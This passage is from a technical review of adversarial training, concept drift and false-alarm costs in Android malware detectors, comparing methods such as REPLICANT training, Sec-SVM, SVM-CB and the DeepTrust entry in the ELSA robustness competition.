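HCC is the clearest exception to the success of REPLICANT training. After 15 rounds, the greedy attack still evaded HCC 51.2% of the time, compared with 18.2% for REPLICANT. A learned attack is therefore not always the stronger test, even though REPLICANT equalled or beat the greedy attack on every unhardened detector in the black-box experiments.

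### Why variety helps

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two training methods to the variety of attacks they produce. The greedy attack always makes the choice that looks best, so it reuses a small set of fragments within any one round. REPLICANT starts each round untrained and tries many combinations before settling on good ones. The procedure saves every successful attack along the way, so the detector trains on inefficient attacks as well as efficient ones.

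The made-up SMS malware has a score of 1.3, and three code fragments would lower it by 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5, so any one of them is enough to evade the detector. The greedy attack picks the fragment worth 2.0, and retraining teaches the detector to ignore it. In the next round the attack switches to the one worth 1.6 and succeeds again. An attacker that experiments would probably use all three fragments in the first round, and the detector could learn about them together.

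If there were only three fragments, the greedy attack would have used them all after three rounds. McFadden and colleagues had 3,143 that affect Drebin's features. The greedy attack picks different fragments for different malware samples, so it uses more than one per round, but 15 rounds could still leave a great many unused. This would explain why the plain SVM gained nothing. REPLICANT training cut the attack success rate against the same SVM to about 10%, so the reason can't be that linear models are unable to learn from attacks.

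It may also explain why Sec-SVM gained more than the plain SVM. The cap on Sec-SVM's weights forces the greedy attack to insert more fragments into each app, so each training sample exposes the detector to more of them. If so, the cap makes adversarial training more effective even though it offers little protection alone. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for DeepDrebin's and HCC's good results with greedy training.

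Bostani and colleagues' results for RAMDA's features also support the argument for variety. EvadeDroid chooses its fragments partly at random and doesn't use the detector's gradients. A network trained on EvadeDroid resisted both it and the greedy attack, while one trained on the greedy attack was much weaker against EvadeDroid. Bostani and colleagues suggest that gradients can lead an attack back to the same few weak spots, so exploring without them sometimes covers more of a small feature set.

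But on Drebin's features, EvadeDroid's random choices did not help the trained network against the greedy attack. Random exploration covers 379 features much more easily than 10,000. REPLICANT may have succeeded on the large feature set partly because of how much it was trained.

Saving every distinct success from a long training run probably yields many more samples than running the greedy attack once on each piece of malware, so quantity rather than variety could explain the results. McFadden and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal numbers of samples, and experiments by Bostani and colleagues suggest that more attack samples can help neural networks. Variety is still the more likely reason for the plain SVM's result, because extra copies of an attack it already recognises would improve it little. For the other detectors, the two effects are hard to separate.

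The studies' results also differ on how well greedy training protects a neural network that uses Drebin's features. In the first study, the trained network gained only 0.3 points against EvadeDroid. In the second, REPLICANT evaded DeepDrebin only 12.1% of the time. One difference is that REPLICANT used the same code fragments as the greedy attack, whereas EvadeDroid collects code its own way. A detector may withstand a new strategy for choosing among familiar edits but fail against new edits.

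### Training a filter instead of the detector

Attacks can also be useful when the detector isn't retrained. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use them to train HagDe, a filter that looks for altered apps before the detector sees them. HagDe leaves the detector unchanged, although McFadden and colleagues describe this work as a cycle of attack and retraining.

The filter relies on the habit of stopping an attack as soon as it succeeds. Two additions brought the SMS malware down to −0.2, barely on the benign side, while an ordinary harmless app might score −3. A small push in the right direction should change the verdict on the malware first. HagDe applies such pushes to a neural network that imitates the detector:

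1. Train the network to reproduce the detector's verdicts.
2. Change the app's features in 15 small steps, each in the direction that most weakens the network's original verdict.
3. Record the network's loss at the start and after every step. For altered apps, it should rise faster.
4. Give the sequence of losses to a random forest, which decides whether someone has altered the app.

The features take fractional values during these steps, so the intermediate vectors don't correspond to any possible app. This doesn't matter, because HagDe uses them only to measure how the network responds. The random forest learns to interpret these measurements from the results of actual attacks, two of which (AdvDroidZero and BagAmmo) can produce rebuilt apps.

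Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attack-detector pairs, using 15,356 ordinary apps from 2016 to 2020. HagDe's average F1 for recognising altered apps was 92.9%, compared with 84.2% for the best of three filters borrowed from image recognition. HagDe's F1 was 89.6% for AdvDroidZero against Drebin.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the filter. The high-confidence version of the 2020 attack keeps adding fragments until the app scores like a typical benign app, which would remove the sign HagDe relies on. The random forest was also trained and tested on the same type of attack against the same detector, so the tests don't show how well it would detect a new type of attack.

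False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. The tests contained equal numbers of altered and ordinary apps, and HagDe flagged about 8% of the ordinary ones, judging by its precision and recall for AdvDroidZero against Drebin. If one submitted app in 100 were altered, about nine in ten of HagDe's alarms would be wrong.

### Deep ensembles remain untested

Neither Bostani and colleagues nor McFadden and colleagues included a deep ensemble. The second study did include a random forest, but that combines decision trees rather than neural networks, so its results are little evidence about Li and Li's design. The realizable attacks by Pierazzi and colleagues and by Scano and colleagues also had other targets. None of these studies tested a deep ensemble against a realizable attack from researchers other than its designers.

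The closest thing is Li and Li's own small test with AVPASS, which disguises apps in a general way and does not search for the ensemble's weaknesses.

The results for single networks don't show how an ensemble would perform, because averaging can either correct the weaker members' mistakes or let those mistakes outweigh the better members' correct predictions.

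## Does trained robustness last when attackers and apps change?

After 15 rounds of training on REPLICANT's attacks, detectors missed only about 10% of the malware that REPLICANT altered. But the attackers in that test chose from the same code fragments as the defenders. A detector could do well on that test by learning what malicious apps have in common, or just by learning to ignore the features that those fragments add. These two kinds of detector would perform differently only when attackers find new fragments or when apps themselves change.

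### Attackers with new fragments

McFadden and colleagues tested the first kind of change by letting defenders train on only half of the fragments. White-box attackers then attacked each hardened detector six times, starting with the same half and adding another 10% of the full collection each time until they had all of it. The table shows REPLICANT's average success rate against the seven detectors.

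| Training method | Attacker has only the defender's half | Attacker has all fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Training on REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Training on the greedy attack | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The detectors failed because they had never trained on the other fragments, not because attackers had more fragments to use. When defenders and attackers both had the full collection, REPLICANT's success rate against REPLICANT-trained detectors was 9.9%, almost the same as when both had half. REPLICANT training was still the better method at every step, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

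In the SMS example, any one of three code fragments was enough to evade the detector. A detector trained on only two of them would still miss malware that carries the third.

Adversarial training therefore seems mainly to make a detector ignore the listed changes. It may also add a little resistance to new fragments. An attacker needs only a few effective fragments per app, so a detector could resist most of the new ones and still miss nine in ten attacked samples.

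The test was also fairly mild. The held-back fragments, like the others, were code transplanted from benign apps, and McFadden and colleagues did not add attacks that hide features, such as DroidBreaker. Attackers are unlikely to run out of new code to transplant, since Google Play had more than 1.5 million apps in June 2025, according to *DeepTrust*.

A success rate of 8.7% or 91.3% could describe the same detectors, so a claim of robustness means little without details of which edits the attacker could make and whether the defender had trained on them. The guarantee for monotone detectors includes these details and holds even for added fragments that nobody has collected yet.

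Changing the type of attack can matter just as much. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) hardened a Windows detector against PGD, an attack that works in feature space, and MalGuise, which rewrites parts of working programs. Training cut PGD's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, and MalGuise's from 13% to about 5%. But training on PGD gave no protection against MalGuise, and detectors trained on MalGuise remained fully vulnerable to PGD. The failure against MalGuise is more worrying in practice, because MalGuise produces real programs and PGD may not.

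### Why detectors age

Apps also change when no one is attacking a particular detector. Developers adopt new libraries, and malware authors drop old techniques. Researchers call this concept drift, which *CITADEL* (2025) defines as a change over time in the statistical properties of malware and benign apps.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, worked out which features make a linear detector age. For each feature j they multiply two numbers:

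δⱼ = wⱼ · mⱼ

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight and mⱼ is the monthly change in the share of malware that has the feature, estimated by fitting a straight line. Their product is the feature's contribution to the monthly change in the average malware score. A negative δⱼ means malware is becoming harder to detect.

One study trained Drebin's SVM on apps from 2014. The address www.google.com had a weight of −0.44 because it was more typical of benign apps, but the share of malware containing it was rising by about 4.9 percentage points a month. Multiplying the weight by this monthly change gives its δⱼ, about −0.021. Listening for the user unlocking the phone had a weight of +0.80, but the share of malware doing so was falling by 2.6 points a month, which gave almost the same δⱼ. On apps from 2015 and 2016, the average malware score fell steadily and dropped below zero after ten months, while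 the average score of benign apps hardly changed.

Angioni and colleagues conclude that malware authors were adding signs that an app is harmless and dropping signs that it is malicious to evade detection. The trends fit that explanation, but they would look the same if malware authors had started using the same web services as everyone else. Either way, drift moves malware in the same direction as an evasion attack.

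Older detectors are easier to attack. In McFadden and colleagues' black-box tests of unhardened detectors, the REPLICANT attack got 70.0% of previously detected malware past the detector when the malware came from the same year as the training data. The rate rose to 78.7% for malware from one year later, 89.4% for two years later and 95.4% for three years later. The malware that an old detector still catches is probably closer, on average, to the detector's decision boundary, so the attacker has to change less. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that most evasion tests nevertheless treat the population of apps as fixed.

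### Capping the features that age badly

Angioni and colleagues used their measure to build SVM-CB ("SVM with custom bounds"). Like Sec-SVM, it clips weights after each training step, but it caps only the weights of the roughly 100 features with the most negative δⱼ, which accounted for most of the decline. They tried a loose cap of 0.8 and a tight one of 0.2.

The plain SVM caught 76.4% of malware in the first test month but only 28.8% by month 16. SVM-CB with the tight cap started below 70% and then mostly stayed between 50% and 60%. At false positive rates of up to 5%, the plain SVM was the best detector at first but fell behind after about ten months.

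The advantage did not clearly last. By month 21 the plain SVM had recovered to 45.3%, while SVM-CB ended at 35.8% with the tight cap and 43.2% with the loose one. Those final figures are very uncertain because the data for October 2016, the last month Angioni and colleagues considered usable, include only 81 malware samples. The researchers also chose the caps and the number of capped features by rule of thumb, and tested only one dataset.

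They did not attack SVM-CB. Its design gives little reason to expect much resistance, because it does not cap the weights of the other 465,000 or so features, and an attacker could use any of them. *DeepTrust* describes a 2025 competition on the ELSA data that included both SVM-CB and Sec-SVM. The competition scored attacks and drift in separate tracks, so good results in both would not show how well a detector resists attacks after two years of drift.

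### Updating a hardened detector

SVM-CB is designed to make updates less urgent, but the more common response to drift is to keep updating the detector, which requires labels for new apps. According to *CITADEL*, there are too many Android malware samples for sustained labelling to be practical. Active learning reduces the work by selecting for labelling only the apps whose classifications are least certain.

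McFadden and colleagues used a budget of 400 apps a month, which is about 9% of the average month in Hypercube. They compared five ways of maintaining the seven detectors over three years:

- No update leaves the original detector as it was.
- Active learning retrains it every month with the 400 newly labelled apps.
- Adversarial training hardens it once, with REPLICANT, and then leaves it alone.
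- The sequential method hardens it once and then applies ordinary active learning.
- The interleaved method, which they call robust active learning, also runs one round of REPLICANT training each month on the malware collected that month, and adds the successful attacks to the update.

F1 over time in the table is the average of the monthly F1 scores without attacks.

| Method | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
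|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Sequential | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Interleaved | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but barely hindered the attackers, whereas adversarial training stopped them almost completely but raised F1 by only 2.8 points. This small gain is some evidence that training on attacks helps a detector recognize future malware, though only four of the seven detectors improved. F1 over time rose from 24.7 to 32.2 for Sec-SVM and from 23.5 to 31.8 for the random forest, but fell slightly for the plain SVM, HCC and DRMD.

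In the sequential method, ordinary updates removed some of the robustness because they contained no attacked samples. Suppose adversarial training has shrunk the SMS detector's two negative weights, for the game screen and the image host, to −0.2 and −0.3. Adding both features now lowers the malware's score only from 1.3 to 0.8, so the detector still catches it. Harmless games with these features also score higher than before, and many land near the boundary, where active learning is most likely to select them. Training on these games makes the two weights more negative again. If the other weights stay the same, the old attack works again once the two weights sum to less than −1.3.

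The interleaved method supplies attacked malware that pushes the weights in the opposite direction. It kept almost all of the robustness, and its F1 was less than one point below that of ordinary active learning.

The main limit of this experiment is that its attackers kept using strategies learned in the detector's original training period, while the interleaved defender trained a new attacker every month. Against adversarial training alone, the fixed white-box attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, but in the earlier test, REPLICANT attackers with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The test periods differed, but the attackers' knowledge is the more likely reason for such a large gap. The 0.6% attack success rate against the interleaved method therefore shows that the method keeps an old attack from working again. An attacker who also retrains every month could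 succeed much more often, and nobody has tested the method against one who finds new fragments.

### Attackers who keep up with the updates

*More Is Never Less* tests something closer to a continuing contest between attacker and detector. Its greedy white-box attacker planned each attack against the detector in use that month. In one version of the test, attacked samples never entered the detector's updates. In another, the attacker altered every malware sample from January 2022 onwards, and the altered samples replaced the originals in active learning, so the detector could learn from any that the analysts labelled. The attack success rates and F1 scores cover July 2022 to December 2024.

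| Detector | Attack success, ordinary updates | Attack success, updates include attacked malware | F1 without attack | F1 under attack, same updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 100% | 85.8% | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
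| MalSets, no monotone constraint | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Learning from attacked malware helped several detectors a great deal, even though they never simulated attacks. It did not help Drebin, a linear model, which caught almost no attacked malware in two and a half years. As in the tests of greedy training, the linear model gained less than some of the neural networks.

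The improvements for RAMDA and DRMD may be specific to the greedy attack. When McFadden and colleagues trained both detectors on that attack, REPLICANT still evaded them about 87% of the time.

In a third version, the attacker tried to keep the altered apps away from the analysts by continuing to add code until the detector was confident enough in its benign verdict that active learning would probably not select the app. This did not consistently raise the success rate, which fell to 20.7% against DRMD but rose from 82.9% to 90.9% against HCC. For the unconstrained MalSets it stayed at 24.5%, but F1 under attack dropped to 30.3.

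MalSets did not need to relearn robustness, because every update keeps the weights of its final step non-negative. Without attacks, its F1 is lower than that of its unconstrained version. Under attack, its F1 was 1.7 points higher when the attacker stopped at the boundary, which is within the variation between runs, and 8.1 points higher when the attacker continued. However, its guarantee does not protect the training data. *More Is Never Less* warns that attackers could add malicious features to benign apps to corrupt later updates.

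### Malware that reappears after an update

An update can also make a detector miss malware it used to catch, even as its average detection improves. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. If the updated detector catches ten samples that the old one missed but misses four that the old one caught, it catches six more in total, but those four known threats can get through again.

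One study tested detectors that update on new data every three months without retraining on the whole archive. With the worst methods, the share of malware that went from detected to missed in an update peaked at 3% to 6%, while with some others it stayed below 2%. For a neural network on the ELSA dataset, the simplest kind of updating lost 3.2%, compared with 1.2% when the network also retrained on all the old data. A penalty for changing verdicts that were already correct cut the loss to 1.1% without the full archive. Recall fell from 84.0% to 83.7%, but on a second dataset it fell from 84.9% to 81.3%, because a detector that keeps its old verdicts adapts less.

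Nobody had altered these malware samples to evade the detectors. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found the same problem with attacked images. An update that made a model more robust on average could still make it misclassify some attacked images that the old version had classified correctly. If Android detectors behave in the same way, an attacker could keep rejected apps and submit them again after each update. The attack's average success rate could fall even if some of these apps got through, so the defender would have to test each new version on the attacked samples that the previous one caught.

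## What hardening costs in missed malware and false alarms

A hardened detector may be worse than a plain one at judging ordinary, undisguised apps. It can miss more malware, flag more harmless apps, or both. F1 combines these two kinds of error into one number, but an app store needs to know them separately.

### One million apps

Suppose an app store scans one million apps and 1% of them are malware. A detector that catches 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% raises 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, because there are 99 harmless apps for every malicious one. Doubling the false positive rate adds 9,900 false alarms.

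| | 1% false positives | 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Malware missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 31% |
| F1 | 62.3% | 46.4% |
| F1 on a test set that is half malware | 94.2% | 93.8% |

On a test set that is half malware, such as Malscan, doubling the false positive rate lowers F1 by less than half a point. In the store, it doubles the number of honest developers whose apps are blocked or delayed. Analysts who checked 400 apps a month, the labelling budget in the experiments by McFadden and colleagues, would need almost four years to go through the alarms in the first column and six years for those in the second.

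F1 also gives missed malware and false alarms equal weight. A detector that caught only 5,000 of the 10,000 malicious apps and raised 1,056 false alarms would have the same F1 as the first detector in the table, 62.3%. It would miss five times as much malware but raise about a ninth of the false alarms, a difference that would matter to most app stores.

### The cost of capping the weights

In the 2017 experiment, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the plain SVM at 1% false positives. Scano and colleagues later reported precision, recall and F1 for both detectors before any attack, but not false positive rates. The number of false alarms can still be calculated from their figures by multiplying the number of malware samples caught by (1 − precision) / precision. The last two columns below use this formula to show the errors per 1,000 malware samples in the test set.

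| Dataset and features | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed malware | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG, 10,000 features | Drebin | 87.7% | 72.9% | 79.6% | 123 | 326 |
| APG, 10,000 features | Sec-SVM | 78.7% | 73.2% | 75.9% | 213 | 288 |
| APG, all features | Drebin | 84.9% | 72.5% | 78.2% | 151 | 322 |
| APG, all features | Sec-SVM | 82.7% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 173 | 321 |
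| ELSA, all features | Drebin | 77.3% | 98.2% | 86.5% | 227 | 14 |
| ELSA, all features | Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 97.7% | 85.1% | 246 | 18 |

(The precision figures for ELSA are corrections. Scano and colleagues print 97.7% for Drebin and 94% for Sec-SVM, but neither agrees with the recall and F1 printed beside it. The values in the table follow from the results of a 2025 competition on the same data, where both detectors had the same recall, and they reproduce the printed F1 scores exactly.)

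The fairest comparison is on APG with all features, where the two detectors raise almost the same number of false alarms and Sec-SVM misses 22 more malware samples per 1,000. With 10,000 features, Sec-SVM misses 90 more but also raises 38 fewer false alarms. Part of that gap therefore comes from Sec-SVM flagging fewer apps, and a lower threshold would recover some of the missed malware. Precision doesn't show this because it measures only the share of alarms that are correct, and Sec-SVM raised fewer alarms.

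A larger feature set may reduce the accuracy lost to the cap, since spreading weight evenly requires many redundant features. This is only a guess, because the two versions of Sec-SVM may also differ in their software or their bounds. The bounds probably matter a good deal. In their 2020 experiment, Pierazzi and colleagues capped every Sec-SVM weight at about a quarter, and it caught 69% of the test malware, while plain Drebin caught 90%.

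On the APG figures, both detectors would raise more false alarms than an app store could handle. If one test app in ten was malicious, roughly the proportion in the original collection, 326 false alarms per 1,000 malware samples means a false positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, a store scanning one million apps, 1% of them malware, would get about 36,000 false alarms.

### The cost of training on attacks

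McFadden and colleagues measured F1 in the first month after the training data, before drift had lowered it much. The detectors used Drebin's features and had gone through the 15 rounds of attack and retraining with either REPLICANT or the greedy attack.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on REPLICANT | Trained on greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
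| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

The mean loss of 5.6 points from REPLICANT training comes almost entirely from three detectors: Sec-SVM, DRMD and the plain SVM. The other four changed by 1.5 points or less. The random forest had the best trade-off, since it lost 1.5 points and white-box attacks on it succeeded less than 4% of the time after training.

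McFadden and colleagues report these costs as F1 alone, without false positive rates. To see how much that leaves open, suppose that Sec-SVM originally caught 750 of 1,000 malware samples and flagged 156 of 9,000 harmless apps, which gives its F1 of 78.7. Two very different changes would bring F1 down to 60.8:

- Sec-SVM still catches 750 malware samples but now flags about 717 harmless apps, a false positive rate of 8%.
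- It still flags 156 harmless apps but now catches only about 505 malware samples.

In the store with one million apps, the first change would raise false alarms from about 17,000 to 79,000. The second would let through about 2,450 additional malicious apps. The F1 score doesn't show which change is closer to what happened.

The same gap makes the robustness results harder to interpret. A detector that flagged every app would have an attack success rate of zero. Attacks on the retrained Sec-SVM succeeded about 9% of the time, which may be partly because it flags more apps of every kind.

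More frequent flagging could also explain the results over three years. Sec-SVM lost the most F1 in the first month but gained 7.5 points over the whole period, while DeepDrebin and RAMDA gained between four and five. An ageing detector errs mainly by missing malware, so one that flags apps more readily would have a lower F1 at first and a higher one later. The random forest fits this explanation less well, because it lost little at first but gained 8.3 points over the whole period. The training may also have taught these detectors something lasting about malware, as McFadden and colleagues suggest. False positive rates for each year would help settle the question.

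Earlier work on neural networks did report false positive rates, and the errors added by training on attacks were mostly false alarms. Applying Li and Li's AndroZoo error rates to the imaginary store gives the following numbers.

| Detector | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 270 | 4,950 |
| One network, mixture of attacks | 130 | 20,790 |
| Ensemble | 150 | 42,570 |
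| Diversified ensemble | 160 | 36,630 |

The single hardened network catches 140 more malicious apps than the ordinary one and raises 15,840 more false alarms, or 113 for each additional catch. PAD's false positive rate on the Drebin data would cause a similar increase, taking the store's false alarms from about 4,500 to 23,400. These figures are for a day without attacks, and a store that expected many disguised apps might accept the extra false alarms. The increase is hard to see in Li and Li's F1 scores on AndroZoo, which fell from 97.3 to between 88 and 94 while false alarms multiplied by four to nine.

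The threshold determines which kind of error increases in monotone detectors, which can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. *More Is Never Less* reports that this constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by almost ten points, but a different threshold could split the same loss quite differently between missed malware and false alarms.

### Malware missed without any attack

McFadden and colleagues report that detectors trained on apps from 2021 labelled an average of 63.8% of malware from 2022 as benign, across seven types of detector and three feature sets. The malware had not been altered to evade detection, and none of the detectors were hardened by adversarial training. The average does include Sec-SVM and RAMDA, which are not plain detectors.

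The same detectors missed 35.6% of the 2021 malware they had not trained on, 86.6% of malware from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. With the stricter malware labels, they missed 15.6% from 2021, 46.9% from 2022 and 66.2% from 2023.

Most of the losses from hardening look modest next to these numbers. Sec-SVM's extra misses on APG and ELSA were two to nine percentage points, whereas moving from 2021 malware to 2022 malware added 28 points. The unhardened detectors' F1 averaged 80.4 in their first month and 26.7 over three years, a much larger drop than the 5.6 points lost to REPLICANT training at the start. The experiments used different feature sets and training years, so these figures can't simply be added up, but the difference in scale is clear.

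The miss rate also limits what hardening can achieve. If a detector misses 64 of 100 undisguised malicious apps, perfect robustness would only ensure that it still catches the other 36 when attackers disguise them. If a tenth of those evaded it, it would catch about 32. An unhardened detector facing a white-box attacker would catch almost none, so hardening still has value, but a detector that nobody updates would miss most malware whether or not it was hardened.

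### A competition with a limit on false alarms

Fixing the false positive rate in advance is one way to compare how much malware different detectors miss. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues did something close to this in the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, held at a conference on secure machine learning in April 2025. The competition was part of ELSA, the European project behind the dataset of that name. Two of the four organisers, Demontis and Biggio, had helped create Sec-SVM, one of the baselines. According to *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, a notice from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, entrants trained on the supplied apps, ran the supplied evaluation code themselves and submitted the results.

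The competition had three tracks. To qualify in either of the first two, a detector could flag at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps. The organisers ranked the qualifying detectors by how many of 1,250 malware samples they still caught under attack.

Track 1 used feature-space attacks, and entrants had to use all or some of Drebin's features. The attacker saw the detector's score and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per sample. The result at 100 decided the winner. A genetic algorithm started with features from benign apps, kept the combinations that lowered the score most, then mixed and mutated them. It could add some types of feature but not remove them.

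Track 2 used a similar search on real app files, again with a limit of 100 changed features. Entrants could extract any features they liked. The edits included adding a permission and renaming a screen. Before each attack, a program discarded edits that it could not apply or that stopped the app from building. This check does not show that the finished apps ran, since many apps in the functionality tests by Scano and colleagues built correctly and then crashed.

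Track 3 measured F1 on four sets of 25,000 apps from 2020 to 2022, without attacks and without a limit on false positives.

Few detectors competed besides the two baselines, Drebin and Sec-SVM. The others included SVM-CB, which caps the weights of features that become less reliable over time, and C-PCT, which Ghiani and colleagues developed to keep updated detectors from misclassifying apps they previously classified correctly. DeepTrust, which applies several neural-network decisions in sequence, won Track 1. The table shows each detector's false positive rate and the share of malware it caught.

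| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Modified apps (Track 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

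DeepTrust's developers ran its Track 2 test separately, and the result is not an official entry. *DeepTrust*, the source of all these figures, gives the detector's lead over C-PCT as 117% in the results and as up to 217% in the introduction. The 117% figure is correct, since 77.7% is about 2.17 times 35.8%. Two SVM-CB entries with different caps have identical scores throughout Track 1, which is unlikely for two different models, so one of those rows may be a mistake.

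Sec-SVM did better than plain Drebin in both attack tracks, with four more false alarms among 5,000 harmless apps and 24 more misses among 1,250 malware samples. But the edits in Track 2 cut its detection rate from 75.4% to 11.7%, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 84%.

The detectors also ranked differently in the two tracks. C-PCT caught almost no malware after 100 feature-space changes in Track 1, far less than Sec-SVM, but it caught three times as much as Sec-SVM in Track 2, where the attacker had to modify real apps.

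### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust contains two neural networks with the same layout. Both were trained on simulated attacks, using a procedure that saves time by updating the network and the attack in the same pass. The stronger network was trained on attacks that changed up to 100 features, with each batch of training apps used ten times. The weaker one was trained on attacks that changed up to 75 features, with each batch used twice, which made it less robust but also less prone to false alarms.

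The strong network also learned from softened labels. Ordinary training gives every malware sample a label of 1, meaning certainly malicious. DeepTrust averages this label with a random forest's estimate of the probability that the sample is malicious, so a sample that the forest rates at 0.6 gets a label of 0.8. This is meant to avoid sharp decision boundaries that a few changes can cross.

For each app, the system then works through these steps:

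1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, the verdict is malware.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, the verdict is malware.
3. If the weaker network's score is below 0.5, a third model compares the app with harmless apps, as the weaker network represents them internally. If that model's output is at least 0.5, the weaker network's verdict stands and the app passes as benign.
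4. In all other cases the strong network decides again, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

The third step mainly reduces false alarms by clearing some apps that score between 0.5 and 0.78 on the strong network. The paper calls the third model an anomaly detector, but the step makes sense only if a high output means the app resembles harmless apps.

The limit on false positives explains much of this design. On its own, the strong network caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, more than the complete system did, but it flagged 1.7% of harmless apps, too many to qualify. The complete system met the limit and caught more malware after 50 and 100 changes, with 19.9% caught at 100 compared with 12.4% for the strong network alone.

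Its developers argue that an attacker has to adapt a third time when the strong network returns, but this is doubtful. An app that both networks score below 0.5 passes as benign whatever the third model outputs, so the return adds no obstacle for an attacker who has got that far.

The sequence may instead help by making the score misleading. Suppose the strong network scores an attacked app at 0.85 and the weaker one scores it at 0.95. The attacker sees 0.85, the output of the first step. A further change lowers the two scores to 0.70 and 0.90, but the second step now makes the decision, so the score the attacker sees rises from 0.85 to 0.90. A search that keeps only changes that lower the visible score would discard this one, even though it lowered both networks' scores.

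The paper reports no test against an attacker who ignored the visible score and lowered both networks' scores together, so DeepTrust's results in both tracks may overstate how well it would withstand a better-informed attacker. DeepTrust's developers also chose the training settings by measuring detection under feature-space attacks with 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as in Track 1. The rules allowed this, but it tuned DeepTrust to that particular test.

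They also compared chaining with averaging by pairing an ordinary network with each of four hardened ones. As described, these simpler chains flag an app if either network scores it at 0.5 or more. Two of the printed results are impossible under that rule, because one chain raises more false alarms than its two networks combined and another raises fewer than one of its networks alone. Swapping the two rows resolves both contradictions. With the rows swapped, chaining raised detection by two to six percentage points after 25 changes and by less than one point after 100, while the false positive rate rose by about 0.1 points. Averaging the same networks lowered both detection under attack and the false positive rate, which in three of the four cases was less than half the chain's. Chains therefore did better in this comparison partly because they flag more apps.

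### A limit is not a matched comparison

The competition's limit on false alarms excludes detectors that gain robustness by flagging many harmless apps, but entrants could still differ in how many they flagged within the limit. DeepTrust flagged 49 harmless apps and Sec-SVM flagged 22. With a lower threshold, Sec-SVM could have caught more attacked malware and still qualified. The difference in false alarms probably explains only part of DeepTrust's lead, since SVM-CB flagged 41 harmless apps and did worse than Sec-SVM in both tracks.

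DeepTrust also qualified narrowly. It raised 49 false alarms in a sample of 5,000 apps, and two more would have put it over the limit. Given the sample size, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

In the store with one million apps, DeepTrust would raise about 9,700 false alarms and plain Drebin about 3,600. If no malware authors disguised their apps, DeepTrust would catch only 104 more malicious apps than Drebin despite the 6,100 extra false alarms, so its advantage in catching malware depends almost entirely on how many do. If all of them used the Track 2 attack, DeepTrust would catch 7,768 of the 10,000 malicious apps and Drebin would catch 376.

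The hardened detectors lost little F1 as apps changed. In Track 3, plain Drebin came first with an average F1 of 79.3, followed by DeepTrust with 78.2 and Sec-SVM with 77.1. SVM-CB, the only linear design in the track meant to resist drift, scored 76.0 at best, and C-PCT scored 61.6. ELSA counts an app as malware only if more than ten antivirus engines flag it. This rule leaves out many of the borderline cases in Hypercube, which may explain why these scores are so much higher than those of McFadden and colleagues. Track 3 had no limit on false positives, so two detectors with nearly the same F1 could still flag very different numbers of harmless apps for a store's reviewers.
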